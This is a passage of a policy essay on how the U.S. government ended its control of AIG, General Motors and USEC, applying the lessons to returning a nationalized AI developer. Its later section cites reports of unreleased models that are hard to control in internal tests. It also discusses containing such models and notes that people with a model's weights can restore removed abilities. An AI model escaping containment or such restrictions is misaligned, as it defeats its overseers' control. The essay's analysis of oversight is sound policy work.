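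Another of the act's rules was a more useful model. Under section 111, as Congress amended it in 2009, the Treasury had to let a company repay its TARP money whenever it wanted, after consulting the company's regulator. The railroads taken over in the First World War had no such way to end federal control themselves. Citigroup and Bank of America each repaid $20 billion of extra aid, according to CBO's *Report on the Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2020). The right to repay was of little use to AIG or General Motors once the government held their common stock, because common stock, unlike a loan, is not a debt that a company can pay off.

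Section 111 also limited executive pay while a company had an outstanding obligation to TARP. Congress specified that periods when the government held only warrants did not count. AIG was therefore free of the limits when the Treasury sold its last shares in December 2012, even though the Treasury kept its warrants until March 2013. A statute for AI developers could similarly settle other doubts about when control ends by stating which leftover claims count.

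Congress made less careful arrangements for oversight of the sales. It barred courts from blocking a sale unless the Treasury had violated the Constitution. It also created a Congressional Oversight Panel to watch over TARP, but required it to close six months after the Treasury's power to buy assets expired. The panel shut down in April 2011, seven weeks before the Treasury sold its first AIG shares. Congress set a better rule for TARP's inspector general and GAO, by then renamed the Government Accountability Office, which could continue their oversight until the Treasury had sold everything.

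### How the Treasury came to own 92% of AIG

By the end of 2010 the government had several claims on AIG, and few of them would have been easy to sell. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had lent the company money, and a trust it set up held preferred stock that AIG had given in return. The Treasury had bought more preferred stock with TARP money. The New York Fed also had interests in two companies that held AIG's foreign life insurance businesses.

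In January 2011 AIG repaid the New York Fed's loan in cash, and the government exchanged most of its preferred stock for common stock. GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2012) gives the terms of the exchange.

| Preferred stock given up | Cost to the Treasury | Common shares received |
|---|---|---|
| Held by the New York Fed's trust | None | 562.9 million |
| Bought by the Treasury in November 2008 | $40.0 billion | 924.5 million |
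| Part of the Treasury's later purchases | $7.5 billion | 167.6 million |
| Total | $47.5 billion | 1,655 million |

The trust passed its shares to the Treasury, which then owned 92% of AIG. AIG's board wanted to compensate the other shareholders, who were left with 8%, so the company gave them warrants to buy 75 million shares at $45 each over the next ten years.

At AIG, the Treasury exchanged a claim that stood in the way of a sale for ordinary shares it could sell. The exchange was harsh on the old shareholders, who owned a much smaller part of the company afterward, but a smaller stake may be worth more if the exchange lets the company raise money. The Treasury has not made a similar exchange at Fannie Mae.

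### The breakeven price and the six sales

The breakeven price is the share price at which the government recovers what it put in. The Treasury had spent $47.5 billion on preferred stock. It exchanged that stock and the trust's stock for 1.655 billion shares, so it needed to sell them at an average of $28.73 each to break even.

At least two other calculations gave a higher breakeven price. AIG also owed the Treasury $1.6 billion in unpaid dividends and fees, and including them raised the price to $29.70. If only TARP's own shares counted, the same $47.5 billion had bought 1.092 billion shares, at $43.53 each. A statute requiring the government to sell once the price reached breakeven would have to specify which calculation to use.

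On the day of the exchange AIG's shares closed at $45.25, above all three figures. By May 25 they had fallen to $28.28, although the stock market had risen. The Treasury's stake had lost $28.1 billion on paper. The January price was probably never a good guide to the shares' value, because private investors held only 8% of them and knew that the Treasury wanted to sell the other 92%.

The Treasury could not simply sell some of its AIG shares on the market every day. GAO calculated in 2012 that the 1.25 billion shares the government still held equaled about seven months of normal trading in AIG stock, so buyers would have had to double their purchases for that long to keep the price from falling. Large institutions could buy more. GAO found that the 19 institutions with the most money in insurance companies had about $3.8 trillion invested altogether, so moving one percent of it into AIG would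 have bought nearly all the Treasury's shares.

The Treasury therefore sold in large blocks through public offerings. The U.S. Treasury lists six of them.

| Date | Shares sold | Price per share | Proceeds | Shares left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2011 | 200 million | $29.00 | $5.8 billion | 1,455 million |
| March 2012 | 207 million | $29.00 | $6.0 billion | 1,248 million |
| May 2012 | 188.5 million | $30.50 | $5.75 billion | 1,060 million |
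| August 2012 | 188.5 million | $30.50 | $5.75 billion | 871 million |
| September 2012 | 637 million | $32.50 | $20.7 billion | 234 million |
| December 2012 | 234 million | $32.50 | $7.6 billion | None |

The Treasury never sold its AIG shares below its breakeven price of $28.73. It made the first two sales at $29, only 27 cents higher, and sold nothing in the nine months between them, when the shares fell to about $20. The breakeven price seems to have worked as a floor. Officials could announce a profit on any sale above it, but would have to explain a loss to Congress if they sold for less.

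But the price the government paid for a share in 2008 does not help predict whether the share will rise or fall next year. A private investor who expected AIG to decline would have sold at $25. The floor did no harm because the price recovered within a few months. If the price had stayed at $20 for ten years, the floor could have kept the government in charge of AIG for that long.

AIG itself bought half the shares in the March 2012 sale, for $3 billion. Buying back shares can speed up an exit when other buyers are scarce, but it reduces the government's control less than an ordinary sale does, because it also reduces the number of shares outstanding. The Treasury's stake fell from 77% to 70%, but would have fallen to about 66% if outside investors had bought all the shares on sale. The Treasury still held 61% at the end of June 2012, according to SIGTARP's *AIG Remains in TARP as TARP's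 Largest Investment* (2012), a report by the program's inspector general. The Treasury gave up its majority only with the September sale.

That sale was then the largest offering of common stock in American history. A government that owned half of an AI developer valued at $1.4 trillion would have $700 billion of shares to sell, 34 times the size of that sale. Stock markets are much larger than in 2012 and could absorb bigger batches, but selling such a stake would still probably take years. A drafter who wants federal control to end sooner would have to end the government's voting rights before it has sold all its shares.

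### A gain of $22.7 billion and a cost of $15 billion

The Treasury reported that the government had made $22.7 billion on the $182.3 billion it committed to AIG. CBO's final report on TARP puts the cost of helping AIG at $15 billion. Both figures are correct, and they differ mostly because of what they include.

The $22.7 billion covers everything the Treasury and the Federal Reserve did for AIG. The Federal Reserve made $17.7 billion of it. More than half of that came from two companies it had set up to buy mortgage-related investments from AIG and its trading partners, which recovered in value along with the mortgage market. The Treasury made the other $5 billion, including $4.1 billion on its common shares. (The $182.3 billion was a maximum commitment, and AIG never used all of it.)

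CBO counts only TARP, so it leaves out the Federal Reserve's profits and the 562.9 million shares that came from the trust. If those shares sold at the Treasury's average price of $31.18, they brought in about $17.6 billion.

| | TARP shares | Shares from the trust | All shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $47.54 billion | None | $47.54 billion |
| Proceeds | $34.05 billion | $17.55 billion | $51.60 billion |
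| Gain or loss | Loss of $13.49 billion | Gain of $17.55 billion | Gain of $4.06 billion |

The Treasury lost money on the AIG shares it had paid for but gained more than that from shares it had received for nothing. In its final accounting, GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2023) put TARP's loss on AIG at $15.2 billion and the proceeds from the trust's shares at $17.5 billion, for a net gain of $2.3 billion. The Treasury's own figure is $2.7 billion higher, presumably mainly because of interest. The official cost estimates include the cost of borrowing the money the government put into AIG, while the Treasury compared only the cash it paid out with the cash it got back.

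A popular explanation for the gap between the Treasury's and CBO's figures is that CBO uses fair-value accounting, which includes a charge for risk. *Treasury Sells Remaining Shares in AIG*, a note by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), gave this explanation on the day the Treasury announced the last sale. Section 123 of the 2008 act did require such a charge. CBO (2012) describes a method that discounts future payments at the Treasury's borrowing rate plus the extra return a private investor would want for taking the risk.

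Suppose the government invests $100 in a shaky company and expects to get $110 back in two years. If it can borrow at 2%, the $110 is worth about $106 today, and the investment looks like a gain of $6. If a private investor would have insisted on 8%, the same $110 is worth only about $94, and the investment is a cost of $6. In the second calculation, the government has subsidized the company by accepting a lower return than a private investor would have.

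This is the right way to judge a rescue before it happens, because taxpayers would bear the loss if it failed. But the method cannot explain much of CBO's final figure for AIG. According to its 2020 report, CBO adjusted the actual gains and losses on completed deals using ordinary Treasury interest rates, and added a charge for risk only to the few investments that remained. Most of the gap comes from the trust's shares and the Federal Reserve's profits.

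Neither figure includes the help AIG received through the tax system. A company that changes hands normally loses most of its right to use past losses to reduce future taxes. The Treasury waived this rule for companies it had rescued. AIG reported net income of $18.5 billion for 2011, which GAO attributed mainly to a tax benefit and to businesses AIG had sold. Its continuing operations lost $1.1 billion before tax. Investors who bought AIG's shares were paying partly for lower future tax bills, so the Treasury would later lose in taxes some of what it earned from the sales. In the 1985 plan to sell Conrail, by contrast, the buyer had agreed to give up the company's accumulated tax deductions.

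A profit on the shares also does not show whether the rescue was wise. In *Too early to call AIG bailout a success*, Cendrowski (2012) worried that future administrations would cite the profit as proof that bailouts work, and that AIG's managers could now expect another rescue however badly they behaved. This seems right. The sale price depended partly on the stock market in 2012 and would have been much the same whether or not the rescue had encouraged recklessness elsewhere.

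### General Motors

The Treasury gave General Motors about $49.5 billion in return for 60.8% of the new company, $2.1 billion of preferred stock and a debt that General Motors soon repaid. After the debt repayment and the proceeds from the preferred stock, the Treasury needed about $44 for each of its 912 million common shares to recover the rest of its money.

GAO's November 2009 report, *Troubled Asset Relief Program*, examined how the Treasury planned to sell its stakes in General Motors and Chrysler. Just Auto reported that GAO told Congress the Treasury would probably not recover all its money from either company by any method of sale, because the companies' values would have had to grow so much. Most of the loss therefore resulted from the terms of the rescue.

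The Treasury first sold General Motors shares in November 2010, at $33 each, when the company returned to the stock market. In December 2012 General Motors bought back 200 million shares from the Treasury at $27.50 each, about 8% above the market price. The Treasury sold its last 300 million shares gradually during 2013, and by the final sale in December the price was around $40.

A sale below breakeven raises the breakeven price of the shares that remain, because fewer shares have to make up for the loss.

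| Sale | Shares sold | Price | Approximate breakeven price for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any sale | None | | $44 |
| November 2010 | 412 million | $33.00 | $53 |
| December 2012 | 200 million | $27.50 | $70 |

By 2013 the Treasury would have needed $70 a share to break even on General Motors, whose shares had never traded much above $40. At AIG the break-even price had been close enough to wait for, but at General Motors it kept moving further from the market price, and the Treasury sold without regard to it.

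The Congressional Research Service reports a shortfall of about $10.5 billion on General Motors. TARP's inspector general later put the loss at $11.2 billion, after the Treasury wrote off an $826 million claim on the old, bankrupt company. CBO gives a loss of $14 billion for General Motors and Chrysler together, but a cost of $12 billion for the whole auto program, partly because the government made about $1 billion on the two companies' lending businesses. A figure described as the cost of the auto bailout may therefore cover General Motors alone, both carmakers, or the whole program.

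### Selling soon or selling well

The Congressional Oversight Panel (2011) criticized the Treasury's first sale of General Motors shares because selling so many below breakeven had made it much less likely that taxpayers would get all their money back. The Treasury replied that it wanted to end government ownership of the car industry as quickly as possible. The panel thought this goal might well be reasonable, but complained that the Treasury had also said at various times that it wanted to save jobs and to get the best return for taxpayers, so no outsider could tell whether it had succeeded.

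GAO raised the same difficulty a few months later. The full title of its *TARP* (2011) includes the words "Treasury's Exit from GM and Chrysler Highlights Competing Goals." In its 2012 report on AIG, GAO accepted that maximizing taxpayers' returns was a reasonable aim for a shareholder, but noted that the Treasury was also trying to end its investment as soon as practical. These aims conflict whenever officials expect the share price to rise.

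The panel also suspected that the Treasury had settled its claim on Chrysler Financial, a car lender, without fully examining what the business was worth. The lender later found a buyer. According to HuffPost, the Treasury answered that it had studied the deal for several months and hired an independent adviser to value the company and look for other buyers. Ron Bloom, who ran the auto rescues, said the government was leaving the industry responsibly and that the bailouts had prevented widespread hardship.

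Bloom may well have been right about the hardship, but that justifies the rescue in 2009, not selling at $33 in 2010. The statute also gave little support for leaving quickly. Section 113 directed the Treasury to wait for the best market and the highest return. It also directed the Treasury to consider the program's wider economic benefits, which gave officials some room, but it did not mention ending government ownership. The Treasury could still put speed first, because the Secretary decided what would maximize the return and courts could hardly intervene.

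If the Treasury had waited to sell the General Motors shares from its first two sales until the price reached $40, it would have received about $5.4 billion more, roughly half its eventual loss. But no one in 2010 knew that the price would rise that high. In the summer of 2012 it was below $20, and the Treasury could have been forced to sell then. Waiting would also have left the government with a majority of the country's largest carmaker for three more years, while it regulated the safety and fuel economy of that company's cars and its competitors'. General Motors paid 8% above the market price to buy back part of the government's stake, so its managers evidently thought that government ownership was a disadvantage to the company.

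The Treasury was probably right to sell early, but it should not have needed a strained reading of the statute to do it. Congress had ranked its aims more clearly for Conrail, putting raising money after keeping the railroad in business and the trains running. A clear ranking would matter even more for an AI developer, because the government could raise the value of its shares by approving the company's new models quickly and its rivals' slowly, and an instruction to maximize the return would give officials a reason to do so.

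Britain's experience with NatWest suggests that waiting longer to sell does not reliably reduce the loss. The British government put £45.5 billion into the bank, then called Royal Bank of Scotland, in 2008 and 2009, and at one point owned 84% of it. It paid an average of about £5 a share. It sold a first batch at £3.30 in 2015 and another at £2.71 in 2018, and the price came close to what it had paid only toward the end. When it sold its last shares in May 2025, after more than 16 years, it had recovered about £35 billion, including dividends and fees. It lost about £10.5 billion, or 23% of its investment, compared with 21% for General Motors. The comparison is rough because the companies were in different industries and markets, but the British government also paid interest throughout on the money it had borrowed.

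In its last few years as a shareholder, the British government sold many of its shares through a standing plan that let a bank sell small amounts on the market each day. The Treasury used a similar method for the last General Motors shares. This seems a sensible default because no official has to pick the best time to sell, a single bad day does little damage, and everyone can see roughly when the government will have sold out. It works only when the stake is small enough for normal trading to absorb, so a government with a very large stake would first have to sell part of it through public offerings.

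### The Starr lawsuit

Starr International was AIG's largest private shareholder when the government rescued it. Starr was run by Maurice Greenberg, who had been AIG's chief executive for almost four decades. In November 2011 Starr sued the United States in the Court of Federal Claims for at least $25 billion. It argued that the Federal Reserve had no right to demand nearly 80% of AIG in return for a loan, and that the government had taken this stake from the existing shareholders without paying them.

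The case was about the stake that became the trust's 562.9 million shares, which brought in $17.5 billion. Having to hand over that money would have turned the Treasury's $5 billion gain on AIG into a loss of more than $12 billion.

The Treasury sold its last shares and its warrants while the case was in its early stages. In January 2013 AIG's board considered joining the suit but decided against it, after a public outcry at the idea of the company suing the taxpayers who had saved it. The trial began in September 2014. In June 2015 Judge Thomas Wheeler ruled that the Federal Reserve had exceeded its legal powers, but he awarded Starr nothing. He found that the shareholders had lost nothing by giving up most of their shares, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and the shares would have been worthless.

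In 2017 an appeals court threw out the finding that the Federal Reserve had broken the law. It held that any claim over the government's stake belonged to AIG, not to its shareholders, and AIG had chosen not to sue. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2018, five years after the government gave up its last interest in the company. The courts never settled whether the government may take shares as a condition of an emergency loan.

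The government could not count on the same result with an AI developer. Judge Wheeler awarded no damages because AIG was about to fail. If the government took a stake in a healthy developer because its models were dangerous, the shares would have been valuable without federal help, so the owners' loss could be enormous.

Under the appeals court's reasoning, only the company can sue. If the government chooses the company's board during federal control, the government's own directors would decide whether to sue it. AIG's board at least made that decision after the Treasury had sold its shares. An AI statute could let the former owners appoint someone to bring the company's claims, or pause the filing deadline for those claims until the company has an independent board again.

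## Returning a company that holds dangerous technology

The Treasury could sell its AIG and General Motors shares to almost anyone, but it had to be more careful with USEC, the government's uranium enrichment company. Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235, the form of uranium that splits easily in a reactor or a bomb. Power plants need fuel with up to about 5% uranium-235 and weapons need about 90%, but a company that can make the fuel already knows much of what it would need to make weapons material.

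The government built USEC's two plants, at Paducah, Kentucky, and Portsmouth, Ohio, in the 1950s to enrich uranium for defense. By the 1990s they were supplying fuel to power companies, and in 1993 the government moved the business from the Department of Energy into a corporation it could sell.

### The conditions of sale

The Energy Policy Act of 1992 required USEC's board to make four findings before a sale. The government had to receive at least what USEC was worth to it as a public corporation. The sale had to protect against foreign ownership, control or domination, and protect public health and the national defense. It also had to leave reasonable assurance that the country could enrich enough uranium for its power companies. Gary Gensler, a Treasury under secretary, listed these requirements at a hearing published as the House Committee on Commerce's *Privatization of the U.S. Enrichment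 Corporation* (2000).

In the USEC Privatization Act of 1996, Congress also required the sale to provide for the company's long-term viability, keep the two plants running, and maintain a reliable and economical domestic source of uranium mining, conversion and enrichment. (Conversion turns mined uranium into the compound that the plants enrich.) Congress put raising money last among its goals for the sale, as it had with Conrail.

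The limits on foreign ownership continued after the sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees nuclear safety, had to certify the plants at least every five years and could not certify them if a foreign owner controlled the company. For the first three years, the act also barred anyone, American or foreign, from acquiring more than 10% of the votes, according to the U.S. Code's *United States Enrichment Corporation Privatization* (2014). Congress had used the same limit for Conrail, and although it is a blunt way to keep out foreign buyers, counting votes is much easier for officials than tracing foreign influence.

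Congress kept the most dangerous equipment out of the sale. USEC leased its plants from the Department of Energy, and the act forbade the department to lease USEC any facility needed to make highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20% uranium-235). USEC could have access to those facilities only for other work.

The duty to keep a domestic supply was hard to enforce. Before the sale, officials had to predict that the supply would last. Afterward, each time the NRC certified the plants, it had to check that certification would not harm the supply. But if USEC failed this test, the obvious penalty was to refuse the certificate, which would have shut the plants and ended the supply that Congress wanted to protect.

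The Treasury added its own contract a few days before the sale. USEC promised to keep both plants open until January 2005, to lay off no more than 500 plant workers in roughly the first two years, and not to sell its enrichment business for three years. The promise about the plants would lapse if a "Significant Event" threatened the company's viability. These events included losing an investment-grade credit rating, which marks a company as a fairly safe borrower.

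### The sale and the Russian uranium

USEC's board prepared a public offering and a private sale at the same time to compare them. The best private bid, led by the investment firm Carlyle, was $1.9 billion, but it would have left USEC with $1.2 billion of debt and cut about 1,400 jobs within two years. The board chose the public offering. On July 28, 1998, the government sold 100 million shares at about $14 each. With $550 million of new debt, the total came to $1.9 billion, according to USEC Inc., the private company. GAO found that the government received about $800 million more than earlier estimates.

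The government gained less from the sale than the proceeds suggested. The new company had to repay the $550 million, and the government had also given it a large stock of uranium. The consultant Shelby Brewer told the House committee that the uranium was valued at about $1 billion. Joseph Stiglitz, who had opposed the sale as chairman of President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, said that anybody can sell uranium. He valued the enrichment business at roughly $900 million.

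Stiglitz's main objection concerned Russia. In 1993 the United States had agreed to buy, over twenty years, 500 metric tons of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian weapons, equivalent to about 20,000 warheads. Russia would dilute the uranium into reactor fuel and expected to earn about $12 billion, according to GAO. USEC bought the fuel as the U.S. government's agent and supplied it to power companies.

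A private USEC would lose money on this arrangement whenever it could enrich uranium more cheaply itself. If it could do a unit of enrichment for $70 but had to pay Russia $90, each unit it bought would cost its shareholders $20, while the government wanted it to buy as much as possible. Stiglitz testified that even before the sale, USEC had declined a Russian offer of extra deliveries and made a payment that he could interpret only as hush money. Government Executive (1997) had reported doubts about whether a private USEC would make unprofitable purchases, so officials knew about the conflict well before the sale.

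USEC had agreed to pay Russia a price that rose with inflation, and market prices then fell. In late 1999, within a year and a half of its privatization, USEC asked for $200 million in federal help and considered giving up its role as agent. Congress did not provide the money, the administration looked for other agents, and on December 1 USEC decided to continue. Ernest Moniz, the under secretary of energy, took this as evidence that the Russian contract was still worth having. The purchases continued until 2013 and reached the full 500 tons.

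Stiglitz had doubted that the threat of replacement would control USEC's behavior. It seems to have helped here, because another company could have bought and resold the Russian fuel. But no other company could have taken over enrichment at Paducah and Portsmouth at short notice, so the government had much less leverage over the plants.

### What the conditions secured

No foreign buyer took over USEC, and the government kept the facilities for making highly enriched uranium. The conditions meant to protect the domestic supply were much less effective.

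In February 2000, nineteen months after the sale, the two main credit rating agencies cut USEC below investment grade. The NRC had planned to pass USEC automatically on the supply test as long as its rating held up, so the NRC had to reopen its review. The downgrade was also one of the Treasury's Significant Events, which gave USEC grounds to close a plant. A promise to keep plants open is of little use if it lapses when the company gets into trouble, because that is when the company has more reason to close them.

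USEC could also affect its own rating. Standard & Poor's downgraded the company the day after USEC announced weaker forecasts, layoffs, a lower dividend and a plan to buy back shares. Buying back shares uses up cash that would otherwise reassure lenders. An escape clause should depend on something the company cannot bring about itself.

Government Executive (2001) reported that USEC's shares had fallen to $4.37 by January 2001, less than a third of the offering price. USEC stopped enriching uranium at Portsmouth, and from 2001 to 2011 the Department of Energy paid the company to maintain the idle plant and prepare it for cleanup, according to GAO's *Department of Energy* (2015). GAO counted 23 transactions between the department and the company after the sale. USEC stopped enriching uranium altogether in May 2013, filed for bankruptcy in March 2014, and emerged that September as Centrus Energy.

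The department needed enriched uranium to make tritium, a form of hydrogen that increases the power of nuclear weapons, and it could not simply buy the uranium from another supplier. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2014) gives the department's view that international agreements required it to use American technology for such purposes, and USEC was the only company that had any. The other enrichment plant in the United States belonged to Urenco, a European company. Investors had noticed this dependence early. Representative Bart Stupak told the 2000 hearing about a report that recommended USEC's junk bonds because the government would not let the company fail.

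Some of this would probably have happened under government ownership too. The plants used an old process in which electricity made up about half the cost. USEC had counted on replacing it with a laser method developed by the government, but gave up on the laser method in June 1999. The government could still have paid for a new plant on security grounds, even if the fuel was expensive. After the sale, that investment depended on a company with falling profits and a poor credit rating.

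The uranium that the government had given USEC to raise its value caused further damage. Congress had limited how quickly USEC could sell the uranium it received under the 1996 act, but the company held other stocks without such limits. Its sales to raise cash helped push down the price of uranium. The 1996 act was also supposed to protect American uranium miners, but their trade association told the committee that they would produce about 3 million pounds in 2000, down from 6.3 million in 1996. Moniz agreed that USEC's sales had contributed to the low prices, though he said other sellers had too.

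It is also unclear how carefully USEC's board considered security. Representative Ted Strickland, whose district included the Portsmouth plant, said that one of the five directors had asked for a national security briefing before the final decision and that the chairman had refused. Gensler replied that the administration's security officials had reviewed the matter thoroughly. An AI statute could avoid such disputes by requiring the security agencies to issue a written finding and giving every director with a clearance the right to read it.

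### What an AI developer would get back

The 1996 act listed what passed to the private company, including equipment, inventories, contracts, cash and all of USEC's records. The government had transferred about 45,000 metric tons of natural uranium before the sale, and some 9,550 tons turned out to contain too much technetium, a radioactive metal. GAO's *U.S. Enrichment Corporation Privatization* reports that the Department of Energy compensated USEC for cleaning the contaminated uranium. An AI statute should therefore require someone to test the property as well as list it.

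Model weights from before the takeover should be the easiest item to return, because the company trained and owns them. But the government may have changed them, for instance by removing safety training so that the military could use the model. An independent custodian should store a copy on the first day of control and record its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The owners could then confirm that they were getting back the original model. The government should also give them a record of every change it made to later versions.

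Ownership of weights trained during federal control is harder to settle, because the government would have paid for the training but relied on the company's staff, code and data. If the government kept these weights, the company could return to private hands with only an outdated model to sell. The 1996 act offers a precedent. The government had developed the laser technology, but Congress gave USEC the exclusive right to use it commercially, provided the company agreed to pay royalties. A similar rule would let the AI company resume business at once and settle the price with the government separately.

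The rule would work less well if the government controlled two developers at once and trained a model using both companies' methods. Giving the model to one of them would also give it the other's secrets. The government could give both a copy, but each would then lose any technical lead it had over the other. It would be simpler to forbid the government from combining the companies' work unless both sets of owners agree or Congress specifically allows it.

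Some versions of the company's models may have learned from classified data. Nobody can reliably remove secrets from a model the way a censor blacks out paragraphs in a document, because what it learned is spread across billions of numbers. A user might get it to reproduce a secret years later. The government would have to keep such a version, as it kept the facilities for highly enriched uranium, and return the last version from before the classified training began. This works only if officials have saved the earlier version and kept classified data out of the company's main line of models. Otherwise, a few weeks of careless training could make the company's best model impossible to return. The statute should require this separation from the first day of federal control.

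The developer's computing capacity depends partly on contracts. If the government let the developer's chip leases lapse, or signed new ones in its own name, the company might get its models back with nothing to run them on. USEC had a similar problem with electricity. Congress left some of the power contracts with the Department of Energy and had the department resell the power to USEC at cost. The government could do the same with data center leases until the developer had arranged its own.

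If the government returned only as many chips as it took, the company would be far behind, because spending on computing can grow so quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's has been growing about fourfold a year. That growth can't continue forever, but if it lasted 21 months, spending would rise about elevenfold, and a company returned with its old budget would have less than a tenth of the computing money it might otherwise have had.

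Staff who stay with the company may have learned secrets during federal control. A researcher who worked on a classified version of a model could not tell uncleared colleagues what she had learned, and might find it hard to design the next model without using it. The government would also have to let her keep her clearance, and it might refuse if the company had large foreign shareholders. The statute should at least require officials to tell these employees in writing which methods they may use at the company.

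Staff who had become federal employees would also be subject to ethics laws that limit how former officials may deal with the government on behalf of a new employer. In the 1996 act, Congress exempted people who moved directly from the government's USEC to the private one, as long as they were doing the company's work. A returned AI developer would need a similar exemption, or the people who understood its models best might be unable to discuss them with regulators. But the exemption should not cover negotiations over what the government owes the company, where former officials could be arguing about decisions they had made in office.

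Under the 1996 act, the United States remained responsible to customers for the contracts it passed to USEC, unless the parties later extended or substantially changed them. USEC had to reimburse the government for the company's own failures. This protected customers who had relied on the government's promise. A similar rule would be especially useful if an AI developer had contracted to supply a model that the government then refused to return. The government should pay for breaking such a contract, since the company would be unable to fulfill it.

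### Copies the government keeps

The government can return model weights to their owners and keep using its own copy, which it can't do with a locomotive. The owners get the file back, but not necessarily the ability to keep others from using it, and most of the commercial value depends on that ability. A company can't charge much for a model that the government gives away, and it could lose a major customer if federal agencies ran their own copy instead of paying.

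The Fifth Amendment may give the owners some protection. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property that the government must pay for if it takes them, and it treated the right to exclude others as central to their value. Model weights that a company keeps secret would probably qualify. If so, a government that returned the weights but kept using a copy might owe the owners compensation every year, although a court would have to decide how far the precedent extends.

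Deleting every one of the government's copies of the technology is the cleanest solution in principle, but no inspector can prove that none remain, especially on classified networks that the owners are not allowed to search. The government should therefore log each copy from the first day of control, limit the number of places that hold one, and have a named official certify the deletions under penalty of perjury. The same rules should cover customers' conversations, because the government could otherwise keep this private information after returning the company.

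The government may have good reasons to keep a copy of a model. Investigators might need it to find out what the model did during a cyberattack, and the military might have come to rely on it. Congress could let the government retain copies for purposes it lists in advance, with a date for deleting each one, and leave all commercial use to the company. A custodian should hold the copies so that the agency wanting to use one cannot access it without the custodian's approval. Otherwise, the agency would be responsible for enforcing the limits on its own use.

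### How quickly the models age

Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many tests of AI models into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Congress originally allowed 21 months after peace for returning the railroads. At that rate of growth, a model that nobody improved for 21 months would fall about 25 points behind (14 × 21/12 = 24.5).

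Epoch AI's scores include an actual gap of 21 months.

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1-mini, the best at the time | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| Google's Gemma 4 31B, free to download | April 2026 | 142.4 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the best at the time | June 2026 | 162.5 |

If the government had seized o1-mini on its release and returned it unchanged in June 2026, the owners would have received a model 26 points behind the leader and worse than one anyone could download for free. A lead over foreign rivals can disappear sooner. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 with a score of 157.3, higher than the best American score of early February.

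The pace could change. Before reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, the best score rose by about 6 points a year. At that rate, a model would have fallen about 10 points behind in the same 21 months, which would still be a serious loss for a company that sells access to the best model available.

Congress should say at the start whether the government is to keep improving the company's models or stop work on them. If the work continues, the owners will mainly want the new weights and the people who made them. If the government takes control to stop a dangerous line of research, the company is expected to fall behind its competitors, and the owners will want compensation for that.

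### Models too dangerous to release

Some models may be too dangerous to hand back. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) is based on conversations with more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be safely released, and sources described the models as difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted companies to stop training new models.

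These models are also very valuable. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem mathematicians had been unable to solve for more than 150 years. The government would find it hard to give up a model like that, and the owners would want it back.

The independent panel that decides when control ends might find the company fit to run itself but not fit to release one of its models. The government could then return the model under conditions, keep it and pay the owners, or destroy it.

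Returning the model under conditions would respect the owners' rights and keep it with the people who understand it best. For example, the company could be allowed to study the model but not sell access to it, with government inspectors checking compliance. The conditions would also have to cover internal use, including whether the model may be used to help build its successor. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Mills links unreleased models to some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

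USEC's promises to the government became expensive within two years, and it asked for money or looked for a way out. An AI developer that had spent billions of dollars on a model it could not sell would be under similar pressure. Some employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. A company is most likely to keep to its conditions when it can still earn something from the model, perhaps by using it on isolated computers to solve scientific problems and selling only the checked results.

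Keeping the model in government hands would remove the commercial pressure. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman 2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold, so Ackerman would presumably favor this. But a government agency would also have to contain the model, possibly without the researchers who knew how it behaved. Officials might also call a model too dangerous to return because they wanted to use it. If the government keeps a model because it is dangerous, the statute should allow the agency only to store it and do safety research, not to use it for intelligence work or to save money on software. The panel, not the agency, should decide whether to keep a model.

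Destroying the model is the only option that could end the risk from it, provided officials find every copy. But destruction can't be undone if the panel is wrong. Researchers would also lose the chance to study why the model was hard to control, and what they learned could help them make later models safer. The staff would still know roughly how they had built it, so they or a rival could probably build another within a year or two.

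The law of compensation might lead the government to destroy a model to avoid paying for it rather than to protect the public. The government will probably have to pay for a model it keeps for its own use, but it may owe nothing for one it destroys as a danger to the public. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia order the cutting of red cedars that spread a disease to apple orchards, without paying owners for the value of the standing trees. In 1952, the Court held that the United States owed oil companies nothing for terminals in Manila that the Army had destroyed to keep them from the Japanese. No court has applied these cases to an AI model. Congress could remove the incentive by requiring the same payment whether the government keeps a model or destroys it.

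Russia could dilute its weapons uranium and sell it as fuel instead of keeping it or throwing it away. A developer might similarly get back a weaker version of its model, without the abilities that worried the panel. But re-enriching diluted uranium takes a large plant, while people who have a model's weights can often restore abilities that its developer tried to remove. The company would therefore have to guard the weaker version nearly as closely as the original, though it could sell access to it.

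It seems best to start by giving the company the weaker version while an independent custodian holds the original on computers with no outside connection. The panel would review the decision every year, since other companies may catch up and people may improve their defenses. After perhaps three years, the panel would have to return the original, transfer it permanently to the government with payment, or destroy it. If the custodian could no longer be sure of containing the model, the panel should order its destruction without waiting for that deadline.

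## Setting what each side owes at return

When the government returns a company it used but did not buy, the two sides have three sums to work out. The government owes rent for the period of use. The owners may owe a charge for betterments, which are improvements to the property. The government may also owe damages for property it harmed or value the company lost during federal control.

The simpler method of paying the difference between the company's value at the start and at the end can leave losses uncompensated, because unrelated changes can cancel out. If the government's mistakes took $30 billion off the company's value while an industry boom added $30 billion, the owners would get nothing for the mistakes or for the use of their property. The Supreme Court rejected this method for much the same reason in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), one of three wartime seizure cases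 that supply most of the constitutional rules.

### Rent, lost customers and operating losses

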